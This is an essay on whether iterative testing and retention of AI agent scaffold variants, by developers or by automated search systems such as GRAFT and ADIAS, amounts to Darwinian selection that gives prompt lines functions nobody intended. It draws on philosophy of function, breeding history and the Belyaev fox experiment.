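# Operator iteration on AI agent scaffolds: artificial selection or intentional design?

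## What an agent scaffold is, and what the dispute is about

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, working inside a program that lets it act, such as by searching the web, editing files or running code, and then continue based on the result. The agent's scaffold is everything except the model. Developers seldom get a scaffold right at the first attempt, so they reword a prompt or add a second agent to check the first one's work, run the new version on a set of test tasks, and keep it if it scores better. This process is called operator iteration. It resembles animal breeding, in which the breeder also keeps the best performers and may have little idea what makes them good. The dispute is over how close the resemblance is. If it is close enough, a team of agents could come to have functions that nobody intended. If not, the developers' intentions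 already explain whatever such functions would explain.

### Scaffolds, roles and operators

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a language model cannot sustain a loop of actions by itself. Surrounding software has to supply at least a memory, which carries information from one model call to the next, and tools that act on things outside the model. In its simplest form, this software sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model returns, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats.

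In the broad sense that matters for the dispute, a scaffold is everything around a language model that makes it an agent or a team of agents: prompts, roles, tools, memory and control code. According to Gertler and colleagues, "scaffold" first referred to what developers assemble before a run, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede any task), the tool definitions and the list of sub-agents. "Harness" is now the more common word for the whole surrounding layer; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to a horse's harness, which puts the animal's strength to use. Some authors distinguish the two words, but the distinction is hard to maintain because running systems constantly rebuild their own prompts and tool lists. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that in documentation from the AI company Anthropic, the programming assistant Claude Code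 is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

Gertler and colleagues divide the layer into eight components. Several limit what the agent may access, keep it running or check its output. The important ones for teams of agents are orchestration, which is how the system splits up a task and assigns the parts to agents, and "operational knowledge", which is the standing written instructions. These instructions are only text that the model reads, and no software enforces them. The model may follow them, follow them only in part, or respond in a way their author did not foresee.

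Many scaffolds contain more than one agent. Anthropic's research tool has a lead agent that coordinates the work and hands parts of it to specialised sub-agents, which run in parallel. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a team with a researcher that finds evidence, a builder that works from it, and a reviewer. The slides recommend tight instructions, such as "Return <= 5 claims", over a vague request to be thorough. A system's role configuration is its division into roles, together with each role's instructions and its channels to the others. One model can fill every role, in which case a planner and a reviewer may differ only in their written instructions.

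The operator is the person or organisation that changes a scaffold, tests it and decides which version to keep. The versions the operator chooses from are called variants.

The same model can do much better or worse in a different scaffold, so operators have reason to choose carefully. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which a package of scaffold changes, with the same model throughout, raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 on 169 programming tasks. Because the changes were tested together, the result does not show which of them caused the improvement. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, isolated a single instruction. Two versions of an agent built on OpenAI's Codex had the same code and tools, but one had a short passage encouraging it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, after which a script resumed the conversation with a reminder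 of the goal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, the passage raised mean scores by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Scores rose in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, and changed slightly in both directions on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The gains came with a higher computing bill, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of better use of information from that of additional inference, so an operator who knows exactly which words changed may still not know why the score rose.

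### Two senses of "function"

The heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound. Nearly everyone would say that pumping is its function and the sound is not. Philosophers have given two reasons for this, and "function" means something different in each.

On one view, a part's function is its causal role, meaning what it contributes to a capacity of the system it belongs to, whatever its history. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) says that a part *x* has the function of doing φ in a system *s*, relative to an account of how *s* comes to have some complex capacity, if *x* can do φ in *s* and the account explains that capacity partly by *x*'s ability to do φ. The heart has the function of pumping relative to an account of how the body moves food, oxygen and waste around. A part can have other functions relative to other accounts. A doctor with a stethoscope uses the heart's sound, so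 making that sound is also a function of the heart relative to an account of how a check-up finds disease.

Cummins also gives the example of a factory line, where a worker's function is whatever the worker does that helps explain how the line makes its product. A coding team fits this pattern easily. He adds that such an analysis explains more when the parts are simpler than the whole and their organisation accounts for more of the result. It may therefore explain less about a team in which one model, perhaps capable of the entire job, plays every role.

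In the other sense of "function", a trait's function is its selected effect, meaning an effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait is still there. Animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more offspring with similar hearts, which is part of the reason hearts exist today. Those hearts also made a sound, but the sound played no part in this history. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, considers the awkward case of a patient whose life is saved because a doctor hears something wrong with the heart. That patient's heart is still beating partly because of its sound, but natural selection never favoured hearts for their sound.

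The word "selected" in the definition excludes things that persist because of their effects but were not selected over alternatives. Larry Wright's 1973 article on functions, which reshaped the debate according to Godfrey-Smith (1993) in *Functions*, lacked this requirement. For Wright, an effect was a thing's function if it resulted from the thing's being there and explained why the thing was there. The philosopher Christopher Boorse objected with the example of a laboratory hose that leaks a gas. The gas knocks out any scientist who comes to mend the hose, so the leak persists because of what it does, but few people would call knocking out scientists its function. Garson reports that many philosophers responded by requiring selection over alternatives, which excludes the leak because it was not selected over another that was worse at knocking out scientists.

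Of the two senses, only the selected effect explains why a thing is there. A causal role is a fact about how a system works now, however the part got there. Cummins imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building, lodged in a mosaic, and has served local people as a sundial for centuries. Telling the time is the stone's function, but it doesn't explain why the stone is there. In an ordinary sundial, the function does explain why the pointer is there, because somebody put it there to cast a shadow. Casting the shadow is then an intended function, an effect for which a maker put a feature in place. Intention and selection are therefore rival explanations of why a made thing has the parts it has, and the dispute about scaffolds arises from that rivalry.

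Cummins himself credits selection with less. In his view, it weeds out badly equipped organisms but does not alter the inherited plan that gives any one organism its parts. Similarly, a good test score explains at most why the operator kept a line in a prompt after removing others, not how that line came to be written.

### An invented example

Suppose an operator runs a coding team of three agents. A planner breaks a programming task into steps, a coder writes the code, and a reviewer lists faults for the coder to fix. The team solves 41 of 100 test tasks. The operator then adds one line to the reviewer's prompt telling it to list at most three faults, and the team solves 47. The coder also now leaves working code alone. When it was given long lists of faults, it used to rewrite large stretches of the program, including parts that already worked.

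This example assumes that the gain is real and that protecting working code produced it. (If the two runs of a hundred tasks are independent, a gap of six is smaller than one standard error, so a careful operator would repeat the test.) If the protection had contributed nothing and some other effect of the line had raised the score, the protection would be a by-product, meaning an effect that accompanies a trait the operator keeps but did not help that trait survive.

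The case has three versions, which differ in what the operator knew. In the *intended* version, the operator had noticed the coder needlessly rewriting working code and wrote the line to stop it. In the *recognised* version, the operator wrote the line on a hunch or for some other reason, then found in the logs that the coder had stopped rewriting working code, and kept the line for that reason. In the *blind* version, the operator saw only that the score rose from 41 to 47 and kept the line because of that, and nobody ever learned how it changed the coder's behaviour.

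The final prompts, the agents' behaviour and the scores are the same in all three versions. The versions differ in how the line's effect is connected to the decision to keep it. In the intended version, the operator had a belief about the effect before it occurred. Cummins takes this to be the normal case for designed things. He argues that the designer's belief that a part will do something may help to put the part in place, but that the part's actually doing it plays no role. In a footnote he mentions a near exception, in which a designer sees a similar thing do the job in a similar system and adds the part for that reason. The recognised version is close to this exception, because the operator sees the effect and keeps the line because of it. In the blind version, the effect influences the decision only through the score, and no belief about the effect is involved.

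In practice, agents do sometimes keep changes almost blindly. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve a recipe for choosing training data, rather than a scaffold, over ten rounds of testing. In one log, a change in the fourth round raised the best score from 33.06 to 33.23, and the agent kept it. A language model that rated each round found no concrete evidence behind the change and classed it as a reactive adjustment with a weak rationale.

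### Three questions and two views

It is easy to run together three questions about such a case.

1. Is operator iteration a form of selection, as breeding is, or does it only look like one?
2. Does it give parts of a scaffold functions that nobody intended?
3. If there are such functions, do they belong to the team, or to one of its members, or to the operator?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. A racehorse breeder deliberately selects for speed, so a process can be selection without producing any unintended function. The second question depends on what gives an artifact its function, which theorists dispute, and on whether the case meets the conditions that the social theorist Jon Elster set for explaining something by its effects. The third arises because the parts of the example are in different places. The line is in the reviewer's prompt, its effect appears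 in the coder's behavior, the score measures the whole team, and the operator who keeps the line is outside the team.

On the breeding view, operator iteration selects variants by how they perform. If part of a scaffold has an effect that helps a variant pass the test, that effect explains why the part is still there, even if nobody noticed the effect. So protecting working code is a function of the reviewer's line even in the blind version.

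On the design view, every line is in the scaffold because an operator wrote it and chose to keep it for a purpose, even if that purpose was only to raise the score. On this view, selection adds nothing to the explanation, and in the blind version, protecting working code is a lucky effect of the line rather than its function.

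## How scaffolds are changed, scored and kept

Real operators vary in how close they come to the blind version of the coding-team example, depending on what they look at before keeping a change. Some read every step of an agent's work, while others see little more than a score. Since 2024, researchers have also written programs that run the whole loop, using a language model to rewrite the scaffold.

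### Repairs by hand

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives one of the more detailed accounts of the manual loop. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and let agents distract one another with updates. The developers ran the system's exact prompts and tools in a simulation and watched the agents work step by step. They saw agents carry on after they had enough results, write overlong search queries and choose the wrong tools.

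The developers also fixed how the lead agent instructed its sub-agents. At first it could hand out tasks as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a sub-agent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The developers concluded that every sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. They also added rules about effort to the prompts. For example, finding a simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, and a direct comparison gets two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each. The developers saw a fault and wrote instructions to remove it, as in the intended version of the coding example.

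Anthropic reports that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the sub-agents behave. An operator who intends an edit to have one effect may therefore get several, and the test score reflects only their combined effect.

The company may also have built its design before learning part of why it worked. On its internal research test, a team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. The developers also analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that the number of tokens (small units of text that a model reads and writes) used explained 80% of the variance in performance. They concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem, and said that this validated the architecture, which suggests that the architecture came first. A team uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and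 a single agent about 4 times as many, so the 90.2% gain combines any benefit of dividing the work with any benefit of using more tokens.

Language models now do some of the repair work. Anthropic built an agent that tested a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished tasks in 40% less time.

A company's account of its own product probably favours the repairs that worked and that its developers could explain. It is good evidence that developers make reasoned repairs, but not of how often they do.

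### What revision histories show

Public code repositories store every saved change, or commit, usually with a short message from the developer. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 repositories, mostly of ordinary applications that call a language model. Commit messages documented only 21.9% of the changes. Some messages were as brief as "Tweak prompts", while others gave a purpose, such as getting GPT-3.5 to produce questions in the correct format more reliably.

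Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, studied the scaffolds of five coding agents. They captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases sent to its model, including the instructions and tool definitions that the agent adds to the user's message. For the four open-source agents, they then searched the development records for the reasons behind changes to those instructions and definitions. Only 48% of the changes they examined had a record that directly explained the motive.

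Neither figure measures how often developers guess, because a developer may have a good reason for a change and not write it down, or may write down a reason that is only a hope.

*Agent READMEs* (2025) uses the timing of edits to infer how developers revise context files, which hold standing instructions for a coding agent working on their project. Commits to these files typically come days apart. The paper interprets this as a sign that developers are responding to new project requirements rather than proceeding by trial and error. This inference is weak because a repository records only what developers commit. Someone who tries six wordings in an afternoon and commits the last one leaves a single entry. The pace also varies a lot between projects. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes one context file that changed 49 times in 19 days and another that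 changed 11 times in 148 days.

The two studies agree more closely on how developers change these files. Developers mostly add instructions and modify existing ones. *Agent READMEs* examined a sample of 100 commits, of which 66 added instructions and 32 modified them.

Much of the work on agents doesn't involve prompts. *SelfHeal* (2026) examined fixes to agent software from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face's forums, and found that only 5–7% required a change to a prompt. However, people tend to post on these sites when something has visibly broken, so the sample probably contains too few cases where an agent ran without errors but did a mediocre job. Operators are most tempted in those cases to try another wording and see what happens.

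So reasoned repair is common, but nobody has established what share of prompt changes are guesses. Even when a developer gives a reason for a change, it may not be why the change worked. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that the model's responses often didn't match what the developer intended a prompt change to achieve. This adds a case that the three versions of the coding example leave out, in which the operator has a definite but false belief about what a line does. If the line raises the score through some other effect, the operator may keep both the line and the false explanation.

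### How operators score a change

Anthropic's developers started with about 20 queries that represented real use. They say that early in development, a prompt change can raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and that a few test cases are enough to detect an effect that large. On 20 queries, that is ten more successes, or nearly four standard errors if the two runs are independent. The six-point gain in the coding example would be about one more success.

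Research reports rarely have a single correct answer, so the developers had a language model grade them on factual accuracy, citations, completeness, choice of sources and efficient use of tools. They tried several judges and settled on a single call with a single prompt, because it was the most consistent and agreed best with human graders. Human testers noticed that the early agents consistently preferred websites built to rank highly in search engines over academic PDFs and personal blogs. The automated tests had missed this, and the developers then added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts.

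Many teams have no automated tests at first. When users complain that the agent feels worse after a change, these teams can only "guess and check", according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building such tests. They reproduce the fault by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else has broken. Anthropic first developed Claude Code through quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added tests later, first for narrow matters such as concision and then for more complex behaviour such as over-engineering.

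The guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. A test built this way contains some human knowledge, even if the operator looks only at the total score, because somebody saw each failure and judged it worth preventing. That knowledge covers what the agent should achieve, but not necessarily how any line in the scaffold helps achieve it.

Scores also vary from one run to the next. An agent that passes a task three times in four will pass it three times in a row only 42% of the time. An operator who runs each variant once will sometimes keep a change that does nothing.

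### How a change stays and spreads

A line in a prompt stays until somebody removes it, and Paixão and colleagues note earlier findings that developers seldom remove instructions. Many lines may therefore persist without ever having been tested against an alternative.

Regression tests make retention more active, and they can keep a line in a prompt after everyone has forgotten why it was useful. Anthropic recommends that once an agent reliably passes a test of a new ability, the team move the test into a permanent suite, run it continuously, and expect a pass rate of nearly 100%. If a later operator deletes the three-fault limit to shorten the reviewer's prompt, and the suite includes tasks that depend on the limit, the score falls and the operator puts the line back, perhaps without learning what it does.

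Releases then copy the scaffold to its users. Paixão and colleagues report 930 stable releases of OpenCode between June 2025 and August 2026, or about two a day, and 494 of Claude Code from February 2025. At that pace, a release is weak evidence that its changes passed a demanding test. Paixão and colleagues also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of another agent, Qwen Code, with the model held fixed. Token use per task rose by about 70% without a matching rise in the share of tasks solved.

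Anthropic gradually moves users of its research system from the old version to the new one and runs both in the meantime. The stated purpose is to avoid breaking agents that are in the middle of a task, not to compare the two versions.

### What changes when only the scaffold changes

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source agents, all running GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from real software projects. Between them, the agents solved 184 issues. The best agent solved 147, and only 52 were solved by all five. The best scaffold therefore missed 37 issues that the same model solved in another scaffold, and the other four each missed between 65 and 82 of the 184.

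Hao and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the scaffold. The comparison probably overstates this. If a scaffold solves an issue half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of solving it at least once, so five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more issues together than any one run. One count per scaffold isn't enough to tell how many of the 37 issues reflect a real difference in design. Some probably do, and if so, an operator who keeps only the top scorer discards scaffolds that can solve issues the top scorer can't.

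Rodionov's experiment, which changed one instruction, is much cleaner. The baseline instruction read "Continue working until you have completed your task." The alternative asked the agent to continue while it could proceed confidently and, if it met any problem or ambiguity, to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action". The report went to the script that resumed the conversation. The script never answered the report, though it did suggest rereading the task description if necessary.

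The table gives the change in computing cost and the mean scores on ARC-AGI-3, which combine the levels completed with the number of actions used.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57% | 34.86% | +52% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45% | 52.36% | +25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.81% | 77.33% | +2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.59% | 90.96% | +17% |

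The third row is relevant to the question Rodionov left open, whether the agent used its information better or simply did more reasoning. The score rose by 6.5 points at almost no extra cost, so additional computation is unlikely to explain all of that gain. The agent could still have used a similar amount of computation at better moments.

Rodionov developed the instruction through experiments on ARC-AGI-3 and didn't use the maze scores to choose it, so its benefit on the mazes can't be part of the reason he kept it. A line's useful effect may therefore have nothing to do with why the operator kept it, and the only way to know is to check which tests the operator used.

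### Iteration by program

Watching agents and rewriting their prompts takes a lot of skilled labour, so researchers have tried to automate it. Most of their programs follow roughly the same algorithm.

1. Start an archive with one or more scaffolds, and record how each one scores on a fixed set of validation tasks.
2. Choose a parent from the archive, or two parents, usually with a preference for high scores.
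3. Give a language model the parent's code and score, and in some systems logs of its runs, and ask it to write a changed version.
4. Run the new version on the validation tasks and record its score.
5. Admit the new version to the archive or discard it, according to a fixed rule.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then take the best variant and test it on tasks that played no part in the search.

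The separate test in step 6 is necessary because the highest of many scores is likely to owe something to luck.

Hu, Lu and Clune introduced an early system of this kind, ADAS (*Automated Design of Agentic Systems*), in 2024. A "meta-agent" repeatedly proposes new agents as programs, drawing on an archive of earlier designs, then runs them and keeps the high scorers. Hao and colleagues report that a single search on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, cost about $500 with only 20 sample tasks. They attribute the cost to the reliance on scores. A score doesn't show why a variant failed, so the search needs many attempts and a long evaluation of each.

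In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), the agent improves itself by modifying agent code. AgentBreeder, by Rosser and Foerster, borrows more from biology. In it, a language model produces new scaffolds by changing an existing one (mutation) and by combining several (crossover).

*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) builds on AgentBreeder's approach. Its program keeps five scaffolds and tries to produce two offspring in each generation. It chooses each of two different parents by sampling a few scaffolds at random and taking the best. A language model receives both parents' code, their scores, and examples of their successful and failed runs, but not the correct answers. It then writes a new scaffold that combines useful parts of the parents and adds something new.

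The rule for survival is simple. If Pₜ is the current set of *N* scaffolds and Qₜ is the set of new ones that ran successfully, the next set is

Pₜ₊₁ = the *N* highest-scoring members of Pₜ ∪ Qₜ,

with ties going to the older scaffold. If the current five score 50, 48, 45, 45 and 40, and two newcomers score 47 and 45, the newcomer with 47 replaces the scaffold with 40 and the other newcomer is dropped.

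GRAFT averaged 82.0% on six test sets, 9.8 points above the best rival method. Most of the lead comes from one set of hard calculation problems, where GRAFT scored 96.5% and the rival scored 53.8%. On the other five sets, the lead averages about three points.

In a second experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the same search without the examples of past runs, so the rewriting model received only code and scores. Accuracy on a set of multilingual mathematics problems was 56.7% without the examples and 91.6% with them. On ARC, the difference was only 1.3 points. They suggest that the mathematics gain was large because repeated error messages revealed a mismatch between the type of answer the agents gave and the type the grader expected. The model could not have identified this mismatch from the scores alone. Once a new program converted its answers to the expected type, those failures disappeared.

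ReCreate also relies on logs. Its rewriting agent spends roughly two thirds to three quarters of its actions inspecting evidence and the rest editing. One problem visible in the logs was that coding agents saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. But reading logs well takes a capable model. The scaffolds beat human-designed ones when Claude Opus 4.5 was the rewriting agent, but were worse than human-designed ones in most domains when it was the weaker GPT-5-mini.

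Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADIAS* that most such programs record variants and scores but not which problems have been solved. These programs also judge each variant as a whole, so useless changes can survive alongside useful ones. Their own program, ADIAS, adds a running list of issues, meaning recurring patterns of failure. Each entry includes the evidence for the issue, its priority, the repairs tried and their results. ADIAS marks an issue as tentatively fixed when it disappears from the logs, as confirmed fixed once it has stayed away for two consecutive evaluations, and as regressed if it comes back.

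In each round of ADIAS, a language model picks a few issues, chooses the best earlier variant to start from, and writes a repair plan. The repair may change at most three scaffold components, which makes it easier to tell whether it worked. After ten rounds, the program selects the variant with the best validation score. ADIAS outperformed the strongest competing method by 25.2% on average across five benchmarks, and removing the issue list or the planning step lowered performance by up to 40.7%.

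These programs range from nearly blind search to something close to debugging. ADIAS records the problem each repair was meant to fix and what happened afterwards. Human developers recorded less than that for about half of the changes that Paixão and colleagues examined. However, a language model writes ADIAS's records, and the operator may never read them.

### What people still set by hand

People chose the tasks in all of these experiments, mostly from public benchmarks, and set most of the other terms of the search. The table also includes a system from *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that can fine-tune the underlying models as well as rewrite the scaffold.

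| System | Score | Starting design | Limits on the rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Performance on a benchmark | Hand-designed agents | A hand-built space of possible designs |
| GRAFT | Performance on validation tasks | Hand-designed agents | Fixed instructions for each kind of task |
| ADIAS | Each benchmark's own measure | An agent with a single model call | At most three components changed per round |
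| AgentFactory | Accuracy, cost and speed | None; the model writes the first version | A fixed prompt template |

At every step of AgentFactory, the language model sees all the earlier designs with their scores and writes the next one, so there is no separate step for choosing a parent. People set a target for each measure and a maximum number of steps, and the search stops at the first design that meets every target. If none does, the search returns the design that ranks highest under a formula, also supplied by people, that weighs the measures against one another. In their published prompt, Zhang and colleagues tell the rewriting model that it is an expert in improving agents, give it the task and the history of earlier attempts, and ask it to explain its design rationale before it specifies the new design. Every variant therefore comes with a stated reason, though the reason may not be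 correct.

Some systems can change even their method of improvement. Jiang and colleagues compared ADIAS with DGM-Hyperagents, which combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that improves it in one editable program, so the search can rewrite the procedure that produces later rewrites. Every method in that comparison used the same tasks and scoring scripts. ADIAS keeps the evaluator outside the workspace where it edits the agent.

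## Whether keeping what scores well is a form of selection

Some search programs borrow words such as "mutation" and "offspring" from biology, but the words alone do not make a search a case of selection. Biologists have stated the conditions for selection abstractly enough that one can check them against the loop. Perhaps the most cited statement is that of the geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who reduced Darwin's theory to three principles:

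1. The individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, which means that they differ in fitness.
3. Fitness is heritable, so parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that Lewontin's third principle is too demanding. If tall animals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to success after that. Lewontin's later version requires only that offspring resemble their parents in their traits. This weaker condition suits scaffolds, since a line may do nothing on this year's tests and still be there because it helped on last year's.

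### Checking the loop against the conditions

Variation is present whenever an operator compares two or more versions. The versions also differ in success, because the operator builds later versions from the one that scores best, while the others remain only in the project's records. Inheritance is present too, because each new version starts as a copy of an old one with a few changes, so it resembles its parent far more than it resembles other scaffolds. Lewontin specifies no mechanism of inheritance and explicitly includes cultural inheritance. According to Godfrey-Smith, parent and offspring only need to be more alike than randomly chosen members of the two generations.

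Keeping what scores well can still be selection when a person does the choosing. Godfrey-Smith thinks the division between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance for biology, and notes that preference and choice play a key role in many "natural" cases. A peahen choosing a mate is one example.

Operators most often fall short on the second condition, which requires that a line do better or worse than some alternative and that whether it stays depend on that difference. The many instructions that nobody has ever tried removing fail this condition, because they persist only through copying. A mature scaffold therefore probably contains both lines that were kept after a test and lines that were never tested, and the final text does not show which are which.

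### Whether anything has to reproduce

An operator might write ten prompts, test them, keep the one that scores best and never edit it again. One prompt survives because of its score, but none has offspring. Godfrey-Smith describes a similar case in biology, which he calls culling. A population contains two types of individual, and one dies faster because it is less resistant to disease. The proportions of the two types change even though no individual reproduces. Some standard statements of the conditions for selection exclude this case, while others include it by counting survival as a form of fitness.

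Godfrey-Smith says that culling is part of selection but is not enough on its own. He adds that when generations overlap, as they do in most species, no natural unit of time separates one step of evolution from the next, so the question of what smallest part of the process still counts as selection has no meaningful answer.

Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, treat variation and selective retention as a general form of explanation, of which biological evolution is one instance. Molecules in a solution move at random, and a growing crystal retains those that arrive in the right position. Gravel collects at the edges of a road because passing tyres keep moving it from everywhere else. Neither case involves reproduction. On this view, the ten prompts are a plain case of selection, and any mismatch with genes and organisms is irrelevant.

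This broad view counts a well-tested prompt as a product of selection, but it counts roadside gravel as one too, so the classification is not very informative. Reproduction matters because it lets small differences add up over many generations. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin says this accumulation is what makes selection important, and that if selection consisted only of separating out a distinct variety and breeding from it, the principle would hardly be worth notice. Operator iteration can accumulate changes in this way when each round starts from the winner of the last, whereas a single choice among ten prompts is selection only in the broad sense.

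Another objection is that nobody has a robust account of how artifacts reproduce, and so of how one artifact could inherit anything from another. In *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, MacIntyre (2015) attributes this objection to the philosopher Tim Lewens and replies that technologies evolve through cumulative retention in a culture. The objection is stronger for chairs than for scaffolds. A carpenter makes a new chair from new wood, perhaps with an old chair in mind, whereas a developer usually makes a new version of a prompt by editing the old file.

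### Methodical and unconscious selection

Darwin thought people could practise selection without intending to change a breed. In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), he distinguishes two kinds of selection. In methodical selection, a breeder systematically tries to change a breed to match a standard set in advance. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy those they value less, with no thought of altering the breed. He adds that there is no sharp line between the two. Someone who keeps a good animal will usually breed from it in the hope of similar offspring, and Darwin still calls this unconscious if the person has not set out to improve the breed.

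*The Origin of Species* gives several examples of unconscious selection. A man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of his own. Over centuries this would change the breed, even if no owner wished it to. Two English farmers, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a flock of Leicester sheep descended purely from the same stock. After more than fifty years, the flocks looked like different varieties, though neither man had expected or wanted this.

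The intended version of the coding example is methodical selection, because the operator judged the line by a conscious standard, that the coder should leave working code alone. Biologists often treat such a history as a sufficient explanation. Gleeson and Wilson (2023) say in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* that when people consciously select for a trait, its appearance in the population needs no further explanation.

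In the recognised version, the operator is more like Darwin's pigeon fancier. Darwin says nobody would try to breed a fantail before seeing a pigeon with a slightly unusual tail, so the breeder sets the standard only after the variation appears. Once the operator has seen in the logs what the line does, keeping it is methodical selection.

In the blind version, the operator's decision is methodical with respect to the score and unconscious with respect to the behaviour that raised it. The operator deliberately tries to raise the test score, so Darwin's owner of pointers is not an exact match. But the operator has no standard for how the coder treats working code and no thought of changing it. Breeding for speed is similar, because a breeder who keeps the fastest horses also changes hearts and lungs that he never examines.

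Darwin thought that breeders could hardly select anything except what is externally visible, and that domestic breeds therefore differ little in their internal parts. This is reasonable for fanciers who judge pigeons by their looks, but a benchmark is more like a race. A race tests performance, which depends on internal parts whether or not anyone looks at them.

He also describes a kind of selection that only removes failures. Once a plant variety is well established, seed-raisers stop picking out the best plants and only pull up the "rogues" that deviate from the standard. A permanent regression suite does much the same for a scaffold.

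### Selection of a line and selection for its effect

If the blind operator selected the line without knowing what it did, it may seem unclear what the selection favoured. The line shortened the reviewer's reports, protected working code and added the word "three" to the prompt, and all of these survived together.

In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. He illustrates the difference with a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. All the round marbles are red, and none of the square ones are. Only red marbles get through, so there is selection of red ones, but the selection is for roundness,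 because a green round marble would also have passed.

The coding example involves selection of the word "three" and selection for protecting working code, if that protection caused the gain. An operator could check this with two more variants. The first would keep the three-fault line but tell the coder to rewrite the whole program after every review. The second would drop the line and use software to block changes to code that already passes its tests. If the gain disappears with the first variant and appears with the second, protection probably raised the score. If not, the shorter reports may have helped in some other way, such as by leaving the coder less to read.

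Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had argued that a claim about selection for a trait is true only if an agent consciously chooses the trait or there are laws about which traits are fitter. Fodor held that nature provides neither. Sober answers that facts about causes are enough. Fodor himself accepts that the toy sorts for shape and not colour, which is true because of how the toy works.

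The blind operator is an awkward case for Fodor's first option, because a conscious agent makes the choice without thinking about working code. A defender of the design view could say that when there is a chooser, only the chooser's criterion counts, so the selection was for the score. On Sober's definition, the selection can be for both the score and the protection of working code, because protecting working code caused the higher score, which caused the operator to keep the line. Similarly, someone who breeds from the fastest horses selects for both speed and the stride that produces it.

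### Correlated responses and the farm foxes

When selection for one trait also changes another, breeders call the second change a correlated response. Darwin noticed that varieties which differ greatly in the part people value always differ slightly in other parts too, and he attributed this to "laws of correlation of growth". A by-product in a scaffold would be a correlated response.

The most famous example is a Russian experiment on silver foxes begun by the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and bred from those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into their cage. According to the usual account, within ten generations the foxes craved human attention and had also developed floppy ears, turned-up tails and patchy coats, traits that nobody had selected for. Belyaev proposed that selecting for behaviour had changed how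 several connected bodily systems were regulated at once.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had raised foxes for fur since the 1880s, selected them for both appearance and behaviour, and produced unusually friendly animals. A promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Researchers tested mitochondrial DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes and linked all of them to Canadian stock. Several of the supposed side effects, including white patches, had already appeared on the Canadian farms. The experimental population was also small enough for chance alone to produce large genetic differences between the selected and unselected foxes.

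Lord and colleagues set three criteria for a correlated response to selection for tameness. The trait must appear or rapidly become more common when selection begins, be significantly more common in the selected population, and be more likely in the tamer individuals within that population. The figures they collected on the foxes give mixed support at best. Curled tails occurred in 9% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, white patches in 12% and 1%, and ears that stayed floppy longer than usual in 0.23% and 0.17%. They found no data on whether the tamer foxes were more likely to have these traits.

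Other researchers have defended the experiment. Lyudmila Trut, who runs it, disputes the criticism, according to the Science News article *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story we thought*, though she accepts that under 10% of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive to begin with. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, calls their criteria too restrictive. Gleeson and Wilson accept that domesticated animals share some changes but doubt that selection for tameness explains most of them. They think captivity altered several pressures at once, such as competition between males, the food supply and stress on mothers, and that similar pressures had similar results in different species.

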